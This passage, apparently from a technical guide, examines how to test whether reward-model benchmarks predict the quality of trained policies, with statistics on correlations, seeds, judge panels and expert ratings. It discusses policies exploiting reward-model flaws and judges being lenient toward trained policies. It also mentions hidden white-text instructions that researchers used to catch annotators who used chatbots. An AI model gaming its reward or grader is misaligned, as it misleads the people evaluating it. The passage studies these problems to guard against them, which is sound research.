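Of the metrics that Frick and colleagues computed on human preference data, accuracy on individual pairs best predicted the policies' Arena scores (Pearson's r = 0.71 in the table). Agreement on model rankings was almost uncorrelated with those scores (r = −0.05).

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B chose the voters' preferred answer only 56.6% of the time, yet it ranked the 20 chat models almost exactly as the voters did. Over thousands of comparisons, random errors average out, so a slight tendency to score better models higher is enough to rank them. Errors are less likely to cancel in DPO training, because the reward model chooses between answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and each wrong choice becomes a training example.

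Among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' Arena scores. Developers may have tuned some of these models to the benchmark. The result is a reason not to choose between leading reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average score. Using the weakest category, the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80, compared with the benchmark's headline figure of 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. However, they searched many combinations of metrics and domains with only nine policies to predict, so the best correlations are probably too high, and each has a wide confidence interval.

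### Beyond one policy and one algorithm

The experiment used one starting policy and an offline algorithm, DPO, whose fixed training pairs give a policy little chance to exploit flaws in its reward model. Frick and colleagues also measured whether a reward model's top pick gets worse as it chooses from more answers. This measure predicted little in their experiment, but they note that it may matter more with algorithms more prone to overoptimization, which they leave to future work.

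Malik and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing evidence by reporting PPE accuracy for the reward models in their PPO experiment. Among the nine good reward models that matched the policy's lineage, accuracy on PPE's human preferences correlates at 0.90 with the best-of-16 results but only 0.12 with the PPO results. For PPE's other half, which tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones, the correlation with PPO is −0.44. These figures give no support for using PPE to choose among good reward models for PPO. They can't refute PPE either, because the nine PPO scores differ by only 1.2 points and come from automated tests instead of human votes.

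*Personalized RewardBench* also trained policies with PPO, using six reward models. Its accuracy scores correlated with the policies' results at a Spearman's ρ of 0.37, against 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalized benchmarks. The outcome judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored the policies on the same user-specific rubrics that defined the benchmark's right answers. This is reasonable for predicting how well a policy meets those rubrics, but it gives the benchmark an advantage over benchmarks built on other criteria. Neither this study nor Malik and colleagues' had people vote on the trained policies, so it remains unclear whether PPE's findings hold for policies trained online.

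### Expert ratings

Ordinary users can't reliably judge specialized work. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to write research plans and asked machine learning experts whether the plans had improved. The study is also a good example of how to separate the graders:

| Stage | Grader |
|---|---|
| Training reward | A frozen copy of the starting policy, with a rubric that the policy couldn't see |
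| Choice of checkpoint | Claude-4-Sonnet |
| Automated outcome scores | GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet |
| Final outcome | 25 human experts |

Claude-4-Sonnet serves as a judge twice and also filtered the training rubrics, so the automated outcome scores aren't fully independent of the earlier stages. The experts are independent of those stages because Goel and colleagues consulted them only once, after choosing the final policy. Using a separate judge to choose the checkpoint also helped. The training grader's scores rose throughout, but from about step 120 the scores from Claude, the checkpoint judge, stopped rising with them, so they used the checkpoint from step 100.

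Three experts compared plans from the trained policy and the starting policy for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70.0% (± 5.3 points) of comparisons. On the goals where all three agreed, the trained policy won 31 to 2. Its average rating was 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the starting policy. Both policies had to keep their plans within 750 words, so the trained policy couldn't win by writing much longer plans.

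The experts also compared the plans on five separate qualities.

| Quality | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The trained policy lost on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity. During training, its own grader had rated the plans increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude had rated them less so. The experts' verdict supports Claude's ratings. A single overall score would have hidden this problem.

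Two precautions made the ratings more independent. The experts recorded their preferences before seeing the rubric and were told not to change them afterward. Goel and colleagues also tried to stop annotators from using LLMs, after catching one doing so in a pilot. They hid instructions in white text, such as a request to include an odd phrase, so that a response could reveal whether the annotator had pasted the task into a chatbot. Without such checks, ratings collected as human judgments may come from an LLM.

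This one comparison took 225 hours of expert time. Comparing each of nine trained policies with the starting policy this way would take 2,025 hours. The experts also judged plans that nobody had carried out, so even their ratings are a stand-in for the research results.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Math problems with known answers and programs with unit tests can be scored without a judge, so a policy gains nothing on them from having learned to write what LLM judges favor. But these tests may have little to do with what the reward model was meant to teach. In the PPE experiment, a reward model's ability to pick correct answers predicted human votes less well than its accuracy on human preferences did. Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and preference don't always align.

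In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different LLM judges, keeping the rubrics the same. They tested the policies trained on science questions with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Average scores over five seeds ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, depending on the training judge. No LLM graded the test, so the spread can't come from a grader sharing a training judge's preferences. However, the training rewarded written answers that satisfied a rubric, and a multiple-choice score wouldn't show whether a judge had taught the policy to explain itself more clearly.

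GPT-4o-mini graded the medical policies on HealthBench, although it was also one of the five training judges. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296, below the 0.317 of the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. The overlap therefore didn't put GPT-4o-mini's policy first, but a different grader might have placed it even lower.

The same subset shows how an evaluation setting can distort a result without any judge bias. Answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, and 97% of those from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b hit the limit. That policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, but the cut-off explains most of this apparent failure. On the full English test, with a limit eight times as high, all five trained policies scored at least 0.296, against 0.257 for the untrained model.

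Checkable tasks are most useful when a program can test the criterion itself. A word count can show whether the criterion "prefer the shorter answer" made answers shorter, and a script can confirm that a policy used the requested format. Checkable tasks are also good at detecting damage. For example, the self-praising policy of Wang and colleagues lost eight points on IFBench while its Arena-Hard score held steady. Even if scores on these tasks don't change, the policy may have become better or worse in ways they don't measure.

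### What a panel of judges adds

A panel averages out errors that its members don't share. How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is approximately

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges on a classification task, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the roughly 1,000 test items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Many of these errors came from a shared tendency to overuse the label "contradiction".

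Adding judges from other model families helps more than adding judges from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, three judges from three families are worth about 1.8 independent votes, the same as 21 judges from a single family. No number of judges with an error correlation of 0.34 would be worth more than three votes.

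Both studies measured these correlations on ordinary material, and the correlations may be higher on answers from a policy trained against an LLM judge. Drawing the panel from other model families is a sensible precaution, but the panel still needs to be checked against people.

### Calibrating a panel on the trained policies

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel exposed how a weak training judge's errors grew, compared that panel with human experts. On about 3,200 verdicts in each field, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. But GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had written the answers, not the trained policies. As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, the check therefore shows that the panel is generally competent, but not that it is accurate on the trained policies.

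On the same test of medical answers, the weak training judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. This roughly four-point gap would not have been enough to predict how much more undeserved credit the weak judge would give during training.

Goel and colleagues tested their judges on the trained policy's answers. The table shows how often each judge's overall preference between a plan from the trained model and one from the untrained model matched the experts' majority preference. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

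| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

The raw percentages make any judge that favors the trained policy look better than it is. The experts preferred the trained policy's plans in 70% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose those plans would score about as well as the panel. The panel also scored lower than its best member.

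For medical research goals, where no human experts rated the plans, GPT-5-Thinking preferred the trained policy's plan in 60.7% of comparisons and Gemini in 69.1%, but Claude in only 28.5%. The three judges thus disagree about whether the training helped at all, and without human ratings in medicine it is hard to say which of them to believe. (When they graded the same plans against rubrics, all three favored the trained policy.)

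Overall agreement can also hide the most harmful kind of error, a judge that treats one policy more leniently than another. Suppose people consider a share p of the rubric items satisfied. If the judge credits a share s of those items and wrongly credits a share f of the others, it reports

judged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction s of good responses and a fraction f of bad ones. If s and f are the same for both policies, the measured difference in acceptance rates is (s − f) times the true difference in the rates of good responses. An imperfect judge therefore understates the difference, but the sign is right as long as s is greater than f. If s or f changes with the policy, the measured difference can show a gain when there is none.

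In Goel and colleagues' data, people considered about 79.8% of the items satisfied in the trained policy's plans and 73.8% in the starting policy's. GPT-5-Thinking credited 29.3% of those satisfied items for the trained policy, but only 22.1% for the starting policy. It also credited slightly more of the items that people considered unsatisfied, 5.0% against 2.3%. With these figures, the formula gives judged shares of roughly 24% and 17%. If the judge had applied the starting policy's rates to both, the trained policy would have reached only 18%, so most of the measured gain comes from the change in rates. The judge may have been too lenient toward the trained policy, or the human labels may have missed a real improvement, since the annotators tended to accept items that a plan addressed imperfectly and the trained policy may have addressed them more fully.

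To calibrate a panel, the experimenter should therefore draw a random sample of answers from each finished policy and have people score them without knowing which policy wrote them. The sample gives a separate correction for each policy:

corrected score = panel's average on all answers + (people's average − panel's average) on the sample

In a made-up example, the panel gives policy A an average of 70 and policy B an average of 64. On the samples, people score A's answers 12 points lower than the panel does, and B's answers 2 points lower. The corrected scores are 58 and 62, so B is better. If the correction were about the same for both policies, the panel's ranking would not change. People should also read some of each policy's highest-scoring answers, where exploits are most likely, but should not add them to the random sample, because that would distort the correction.

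### When people share the bias

This kind of calibration uses human judgment as the standard, but people have biases too. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, simply favors longer answers. On hard prompts it agreed with human voters 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it chose the correct one 46% of the time, worse than guessing.

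A reward model trained on human votes may therefore score long answers higher, as voters do, and a policy trained with it may win votes by writing long answers. Four people worked on both PPE and Athene, whose two reward models trained the best policies. Blind voting prevents voters from favoring a name they know, but it can't prevent a reward model from favoring the same traits as the voters. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the scores' correlations with accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on correctness didn't change. Style thus seems to explain only a little of PPE's success.

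An outcome measure can test a reward model without being free of error, as long as its errors are unrelated to the reward model's. Human votes can therefore check an LLM judge even though voters also make mistakes. If voters are careless at random, every policy's score gets noisier, and more votes will fix that. If voters and the reward model both favor long answers, more votes only increase confidence in the wrong result. Whether a measure is independent therefore depends on which reward model is being tested. Human votes are a good test of a judge that falls for deceptive text that people would see through, but a poor test of a reward model that has learned people's bias toward long answers.

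The practical approach is to combine measures that are likely to fail in different ways. Voters reward style, which checkable tests don't measure, and experts notice errors that voters miss. If the same policy scores higher on every measure, a single bias is unlikely to be the reason. If the results differ, the pattern suggests why. For example, a policy that wins votes but loses on correctness may have learned to write persuasively.

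Whether a preference for long answers with headings counts as an error depends on what the reward is supposed to capture. If a developer wants users to like a chatbot, and users like such answers, then that preference is part of the goal and raw votes are the right measure. But with a criterion-conditioned reward model, the criterion can contradict the voters' tastes. If the criterion is "be brief", a policy that follows it perfectly may lose votes for doing so.

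### Separate scores for the criterion and for overall quality

*Personalized RewardBench* shows how to score adherence to a criterion separately from overall quality. Five annotators rated answers from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and separately on how well they met a particular user's rubric. Answers written to satisfy the rubric averaged about 4.9 on it, compared with about 1.5 for answers written to avoid it. The second group also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on the three general qualities. Those answers may have been worse, or the annotators may have marked them down for failing the rubric, since the same people gave all the ratings.

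Using two groups of raters avoids this uncertainty. The first group sees the prompt, the criterion and the answers, and rates only how well each answer follows the criterion. The second group never sees the criterion and rates overall quality. If there are too few raters for two groups, each person can rate overall quality first and see the criterion afterward, as in the study by Goel and colleagues.

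High adherence scores aren't enough to show that the reward model used the criterion, because a generally better policy may score higher on almost any criterion. To separate the two, the experimenter can train one policy under criterion 1 and another under criterion 2, using the same reward model, and have raters score both policies on both criteria. With A(i, j) as the score on criterion j of the policy trained under criterion i, the effect of the criterion is

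½ · {[A(1, 1) − A(2, 1)] + [A(2, 2) − A(1, 2)]}

For example:

| Policy trained under | Score for brevity | Score for explaining the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "Be brief" | 8 | 5 |
| "Explain the mechanism" | 4 | 9 |

The effect is ½ · [(8 − 4) + (9 − 5)] = 4 points. If the second policy were one point better on both criteria, the first difference would shrink by one and the second would grow by one, so the effect would still be 4. Raters who are too generous on one criterion don't change the effect either, as long as they are equally generous to both policies. A reward model that ignored the criterion would have an effect of about zero. When every prompt has its own rubric, the experimenter can instead compare a policy trained on the real rubrics with one trained on irrelevant rubrics, and score both on the real ones.

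The overall quality score then serves mainly to check whether training has made the answers worse. Some loss may be acceptable, since people who don't know that the answers were supposed to be brief may find them thin. The experimenter should decide before training how much loss to tolerate. A larger drop alongside strong adherence suggests that the criterion leaves out something important. If quality rises but the effect of the criterion is near zero, the reward model is probably a good general judge that doesn't follow criteria, and a benchmark of criterion following should have given it a low score.

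## Planning the runs and reading the correlation

Nearly every safeguard described so far requires more training runs, whether for a second starting policy, another KL strength, a placebo reward or a repeated seed. Few budgets cover all of them, so the experimenter has to decide which to leave out, and then judge how strong a conclusion a correlation from a handful of policies can support.

### What the runs cost

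Malik and colleagues report that each of their PPO runs on an 8B policy took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Running their benchmark on an 8B reward model takes about eight minutes. One training run therefore uses as much computing time as benchmarking more than 5,000 reward models.

Reasoning judges need far more compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge for about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours in total. They found that a pairwise judge takes roughly six times as long, so the same run would need about 46,000 GPU-hours. At the other extreme, Brown and colleagues trained 1B-parameter policies in about five hours on four A100s, or about 20 GPU-hours.

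A thorough design might have nine reward models, three starting policies, three KL strengths and three seeds, which makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 runs. At the PPO rate of Malik and colleagues, these runs would take about 187,000 GPU-hours, or four months on 64 GPUs. Their whole project, including training about 120 reward models, used 55,000 GPU-hours. The table shows how to reduce this design one step at a time.

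| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | What the cut forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 243 | 187,000 | Nothing |
| One loose KL strength, with checkpoints saved at several KL distances | 81 | 62,000 | A check that β changes only how far the policy goes |
| Two starting policies instead of three | 54 | 41,000 | A tie-breaker when the two policies disagree |
| One seed each, plus two extra seeds for three of the reward models | 30 | 23,000 | The ability to separate close reward models |
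| The same, with 24 reward models instead of nine | 60 | 46,000 | Nothing further |

The separate runs at different KL strengths should be cut first, because checkpoints from one long run can largely replace them. Using one policy instead of two would save the most after that, but the result would then hold only for that policy.

Whether to cut seeds or reward models depends on the claim. To test a benchmark, the experimenter needs many reward models, because each one adds a point to the correlation, while another seed only makes an existing point more precise. The last row of the table uses some of the saved compute to add reward models. To show that reward model A trains better policies than B, the experimenter needs more seeds for those two, not more reward models. Six seeds for each would take 12 runs, or about 9,000 GPU-hours, and six placebo runs would add about 4,500 more.

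Shorter runs are a poor way to save money. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 600, they would have halved their costs but missed their main finding, because the policies' gold scores began to climb steeply only after step 700. Using smaller policies is a more reasonable way to save, but the ranking of the reward models can change with the policy, and small policies also seem to vary more from seed to seed.

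### Best-of-N as a substitute

Best-of-N needs no policy training. The experimenter samples the answers once, and each new reward model only has to score them. This let Malik and colleagues test 113 reward models on the same 16 answers per prompt. Scores on their benchmark correlated with the best-of-N results at 0.87, and because they tested so many reward models, the 95% interval is narrow, about 0.82 to 0.91.

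That is good evidence about best-of-N, but not about training. Best-of-16 stays close to the original policy and depends only on the order of the scores, whereas PPO also depends on their spread and lets the policy learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models for PPO, and across all 17, best-of-16 results correlate with PPO results at 0.85. Without the three that were trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.54, and among the nine good reward models that matched the policy's lineage it is −0.11. So best-of-N results identified the worst reward models but did not predict which of the others would do best in PPO.

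Even as a filter, best-of-16 needs a lenient threshold. One of the nine good reward models scored 48.0 in best-of-16, below the 49.8 of a reward model trained on flipped labels. But the policy trained on the good model scored 60.2, and the one trained on the flipped-label model scored 56.4. A cut-off of 49 would have discarded the good model and kept the flipped-label one.

In another case, best-of-N predicted PPO very well. *Personalized RewardBench* ranked six reward models by both methods, and the two rankings differ only in the order of fourth and fifth place. This doesn't outweigh the result from Malik and colleagues, because only six models were compared and the same judge scored both sets of answers with the same rubrics. It does mean that best-of-N can substitute for PPO in some set-ups, and a few training runs would show whether it works in a given one.

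### Prompts, seeds and reward models

A downstream correlation contains three kinds of random error, and an interval that covers one of them says nothing about the other two.

| Source of error | What would differ in a repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts | The questions used to score the same policies | More prompts, and the same prompts for every policy |
| Training seeds | The policies that the same reward models produce | More runs per reward model |
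| Sample of reward models | The reward models in the study | More reward models |

Adding prompts is the easiest fix, but studies still use too few. Brown and colleagues compared two training algorithms on 32 prompts per task, and showed each pair of answers to the judge in both orders. At a true win rate of 50%, 32 prompts give a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Treating the 64 verdicts as independent would give about 6, which is too low because the second verdict on a pair mostly repeats the first. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

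Seeds are harder to deal with because each repeat requires another training run. Most of the evidence on how much they matter is recent. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained 1.5B and 7B policies on math with three seeds each, and *QLPO* (2026), which tests a method for shortening a policy's answers, did the same with a 3B and a 7B policy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its runs on programming problems, and *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35B agent to do machine learning tasks. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points. Where a study compares a new method with a standard one, the figure is for the standard method.

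| Study | Policy | Seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B | 3 | 0.46 and 0.44 |
| *QLPO* | 3B and 7B | 3 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B and 32B | 3 | 0.7–1.0 and up to 0.5 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35B | 3 | 1.0 |

With only three runs, if the measured standard deviation is 0.5 points, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3. But the four studies found fairly similar values, so it is reasonable to plan for a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point in a score averaged over several tests.

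That figure may be too low for learned rewards, because the runs in the table mostly used rewards that a program can check, and policies trained against an LLM judge sometimes collapse in one seed and not in the next. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. Its measure of behavioral dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the accuracy reward and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the faithfulness reward. Each run's result was statistically significant on its own, so an experimenter with a single seed could have reported either a significant positive effect of the accuracy reward or a significant negative one.

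This happens because the usual error bar is calculated from the test items and treats the trained policy as fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test items. Those runs used ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the policy also writes its own training data, so small differences have more chance to grow.

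How many seeds are enough depends on the gap that the experimenter wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the number of runs per reward model is approximately

n ≈ 16 · (standard deviation between seeds / true gap)²

and slightly more when n is small. The table includes that correction.

| True gap between the policies | Runs each, if seeds vary by 0.5 | Runs each, if seeds vary by 1.0 |
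|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 6 |
| 1 point | 6 | 17 |
| 0.5 points | 17 | 64 |

In *QLPO*, three seeds were enough to establish a difference in length but not in score. The 7B policy scored 69.0 on average, against 68.7 with ordinary GRPO. Length fell from 9,256 to 6,753, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

Training both policies in a comparison with the same seeds can make the difference between their scores less noisy. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained its own method and GRPO with the same three seeds. At 1.5B, the gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With unrelated seeds, the spreads of the two methods would have combined to give a standard deviation of about 0.76. Two runs with the same seed can share the order of the prompts and other early randomness, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of what they share.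 Pairing seeds takes no extra compute, but it may help less when two reward models quickly make their policies diverge.

None of the three studies in this section that correlate a benchmark with trained policies reports repeated seeds. Frick and colleagues trained one DPO policy per reward model. Malik and colleagues report one PPO score per reward model, taken from the best checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings, and *Personalized RewardBench* also reports one. By contrast, Razin and colleagues ran each of their combinations three times, and *Judging the Judges* used five seeds.

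### How far nine reward models can take a correlation

The third kind of error concerns the reward models themselves. A different set of reward models would have given a different correlation, even with perfect measurement of every policy. The standard way to estimate this error is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

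Here n is the number of reward models. Extra prompts, votes and seeds don't enter into it.

For PPE, Frick and colleagues report r = 0.77 with nine reward models. That gives z = 1.02 and a standard error of 1/√6 = 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, and converting back gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. So the benchmark probably has some predictive value for that policy and algorithm, but it could be nearly perfect or nearly useless. The same r would mean more with a larger sample:

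| Reward models | 95% interval for r = 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.11 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

Collecting more votes would have improved PPE's results only slightly. The confidence intervals from voting, about 10 points either way, imply a standard error of about 5, while the nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of 17. Voting noise therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the scores. Nobody knows how much of the remaining variance comes from training seeds.

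Random error in the outcomes also pulls the correlation toward zero:

measured r ≈ true r · √(true variance of outcomes / measured variance of outcomes)

This lets an experimenter compare extra seeds with extra reward models. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the policies' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and variation between seeds adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 27 runs, an experimenter could train nine reward models with three seeds each. The expected correlation is 0.67, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.92. Training 27 reward models once each lowers the expected correlation to 0.63 but narrows the interval to 0.32 to 0.81. The second design is clearly better, provided that the extra reward models really are different, which 27 checkpoints of one reward model would not be.

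That design still needs a few repeated seeds. Without them, the experimenter can't estimate seed noise and can't tell whether a weak correlation comes from a poor benchmark or noisy training.

### One data set, three correlations

Malik and colleagues published the benchmark score and PPO result of each of their 17 reward models, so anyone can recompute the correlation. It depends heavily on which reward models are included.

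| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark and PPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| All except the lowest scorer | 16 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 |
| All except the three trained on flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Good ones that match the policy's lineage and prompts | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |

The intervals for 0.72 and −0.72 both exclude zero, in opposite directions. Fisher's formula assumes that the reward models are a random sample from one population with no extreme outliers, but these 17 come from at least three groups, which the researchers chose deliberately.

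The correlation of 0.72 depends mostly on one reward model. That model scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below the guessing rate, and the policy trained on it scored 38.0, while every other policy scored at least 54. A correlation is calculated from a sum over all reward models, in which each model's difference from the average benchmark score is multiplied by its difference from the average outcome. This model contributes 86% of that sum. Including deliberately bad reward models is a sensible control, because a benchmark that couldn't detect them would be worthless. But they are easy to detect, so the correlation shouldn't be read as the benchmark's accuracy in choosing among serious candidates.

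The correlation of −0.72 comes from pooling two groups of reward models. The nine matched models average 60.6 on the benchmark, and their policies average 60.1. The five mismatched models average 69.4, but their policies average only 56.4. This gap between the groups pulls the fitted line downward, whatever the trend within each, and accounts for 83% of the negative sum. The mismatch lowered the policies' scores, and the mismatched models happened to score higher on the benchmark, so the correlation is not evidence that a higher benchmark score makes a reward model worse.

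That leaves the nine good, matched reward models, which are closest to a developer's real choice. Here the problem is range restriction. When the reward models in a sample are all similar, there is less for the benchmark to predict and the same amount of noise, so the correlation shrinks. If R is the correlation in the full set and u is the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the narrow set divided by that in the full set, the expected correlation in the narrow set is

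r = R·u / √(1 − R² + R²·u²)

The benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 18.1 across all 17 reward models and 5.9 across the nine, so u = 0.33. With R = 0.72, the formula gives r = 0.32. Range restriction alone would more than halve the correlation but not make it negative. Still, 0.32 lies well inside the interval around −0.26. The formula also assumes a linear relationship, while these policies improve steeply at the low end of the benchmark and then level off.

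The outcomes vary even less than the benchmark scores. The nine PPO results have a standard deviation of 0.39 points, which is less than most of the spreads between seeds in the four studies above. Those studies used other algorithms and tests, so the comparison is rough, but nine runs with the same reward model might have differed just as much. If so, the correlation of −0.26 reflects noise and isn't evidence against the benchmark, and no other benchmark could have predicted those nine outcomes better except by luck.

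Each correlation therefore tests a different use of RewardBench 2. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but it can't be used to pick one from a public list without considering lineage. We don't know whether it can rank good, matched candidates. Finding out would take reward models whose policies differ by more than the seed noise.

### The best of many metrics

A reward-model benchmark can be scored with many metrics, and a study that tries several will naturally report the one that best predicts the outcomes. With few reward models, that metric can correlate strongly with the outcomes by chance. If there are nine reward models and every metric is unrelated to the outcomes and to the other metrics, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.54 among 10 metrics, 0.72 among 50 and 0.78 among 100.

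Frick and colleagues' main comparison covers five metrics on each of five correctness benchmarks and seven metrics on each of seven categories of human preference, for a total of 74 correlations with the same nine outcomes. The ordinary interval of 0.22 to 0.95 around their 0.77 is too optimistic because it isn't adjusted for this search. The search doesn't make the 0.77 luck, since the metrics overlap so heavily that there are far fewer than 74 independent chances of a high correlation, and most people would have picked accuracy on human preferences in advance.

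The simplest protection is to name one metric before training and treat the rest as exploration. An experimenter who has already searched through several metrics can shuffle the outcomes among the reward models, recompute every correlation, keep the highest, and repeat this a few thousand times. The share of shuffles whose highest correlation reaches the reported value estimates how often the search would find a correlation that high by chance. This handles overlapping metrics correctly because shuffling the outcomes leaves the relations between the metrics intact. With more reward models, it is better to choose the metric on one half of them and test it on the other.

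### What six reward models can establish

*Personalized RewardBench* benchmarked 22 reward models but trained policies with only the six scalar ones. It reports a Spearman's ρ of 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO, and concludes that accuracy on the benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

Six reward models can be ordered in 720 ways. A quarter of those orders would correlate with the PPO ranking at 0.37 or more, and a third would correlate with the best-of-16 ranking at 0.26 or more. A correlation must be at least 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. An approximate 95% interval around 0.37 runs from −0.63 to 0.91, so the study can't show that its benchmark predicts better than the two older ones, which had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14.

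The published scores show how fragile the number is:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | PPO score | Benchmark rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.142 | 2 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.165 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.093 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 | 6 | 2 |

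(Accuracy is the average over the benchmark's three domains.) These six rows could support calling the benchmark excellent, mediocre or misleading, depending on which correlation is used and whether the last row is included. The last row affects the result most, because InternLM2-1.8B did little better than guessing on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Without it, ρ rises from 0.37 to 0.90. With it, Pearson's r, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is −0.34. The two Skywork models in the middle are a tenth of a point apart on the benchmark, and swapping their benchmark ranks would lower ρ to 0.26.

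The study puts more weight on NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most credit for getting the top places right. NDCG for PPO is 0.93, where 1 is a perfect score. With six reward models and the study's formula, NDCG can't fall below 0.50, and a random order averages 0.70. Any order that puts the right reward model first scores at least 0.90, and a random order does that one time in six. The 0.93 therefore shows little more than that InternLM2-7B came first in both rankings.

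*Personalized RewardBench* calls the rankings "statistically robust" because each accuracy has an interval of only about three points either way. Those intervals come from the roughly 1,000 test items in each domain, so they include the error from the choice of items but not the error from having only six reward models and one PPO result for each.

The PPO results suggest that training noise was large too. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and the KL coefficient was zero. With Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 before training to 0.36 on lifestyle questions, but fell from 0.12 to 0.04 on arts and from 0.14 to 0.02 on society. The reward model may really be that uneven, or training may have gone wrong in a way that another seed would have avoided. Two more runs with this reward model would have been worth the compute.

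### What a study should report

A reader can check most of the problems in this section if a study publishes enough detail. The essentials are:

- the claim under test (that one reward model trains better policies than another, or that a benchmark predicts which will), and the main metric, both fixed before training;
- how many reward models the study used, how the researchers chose them, and which of them share a base model or training data;
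- a table with each reward model's benchmark score and the outcome of every run, including runs that collapsed;
- the starting policies, with their scores before training and after training on a placebo reward;
- the algorithm, the KL strength, any rescaling of the rewards, and the number of settings tried for each reward model;
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, with both the final and the best scores;
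- the number of seeds, the spread between them, and whether the runs were paired;
- the number of evaluation prompts, with intervals that count repeated verdicts on one prompt as one observation;
- every judge involved in the benchmark labels, the training reward, the choice of checkpoint and the outcome, with any known link between them;
- a comparison of the outcome judge with people on answers from the trained policies;
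- for criterion-conditioned reward models, separate scores for following the criterion and for overall quality, and a run with no criterion or an irrelevant one;
- the correlation with an interval based on the number of reward models, a scatter plot, and the values within each group and without the most influential reward model;
- how many metrics and subsets the researchers tried before settling on the one they report;
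- a random sample of each policy's answers, along with some of its highest-scoring ones;
- the GPU-hours per run, so that others can plan a replication.
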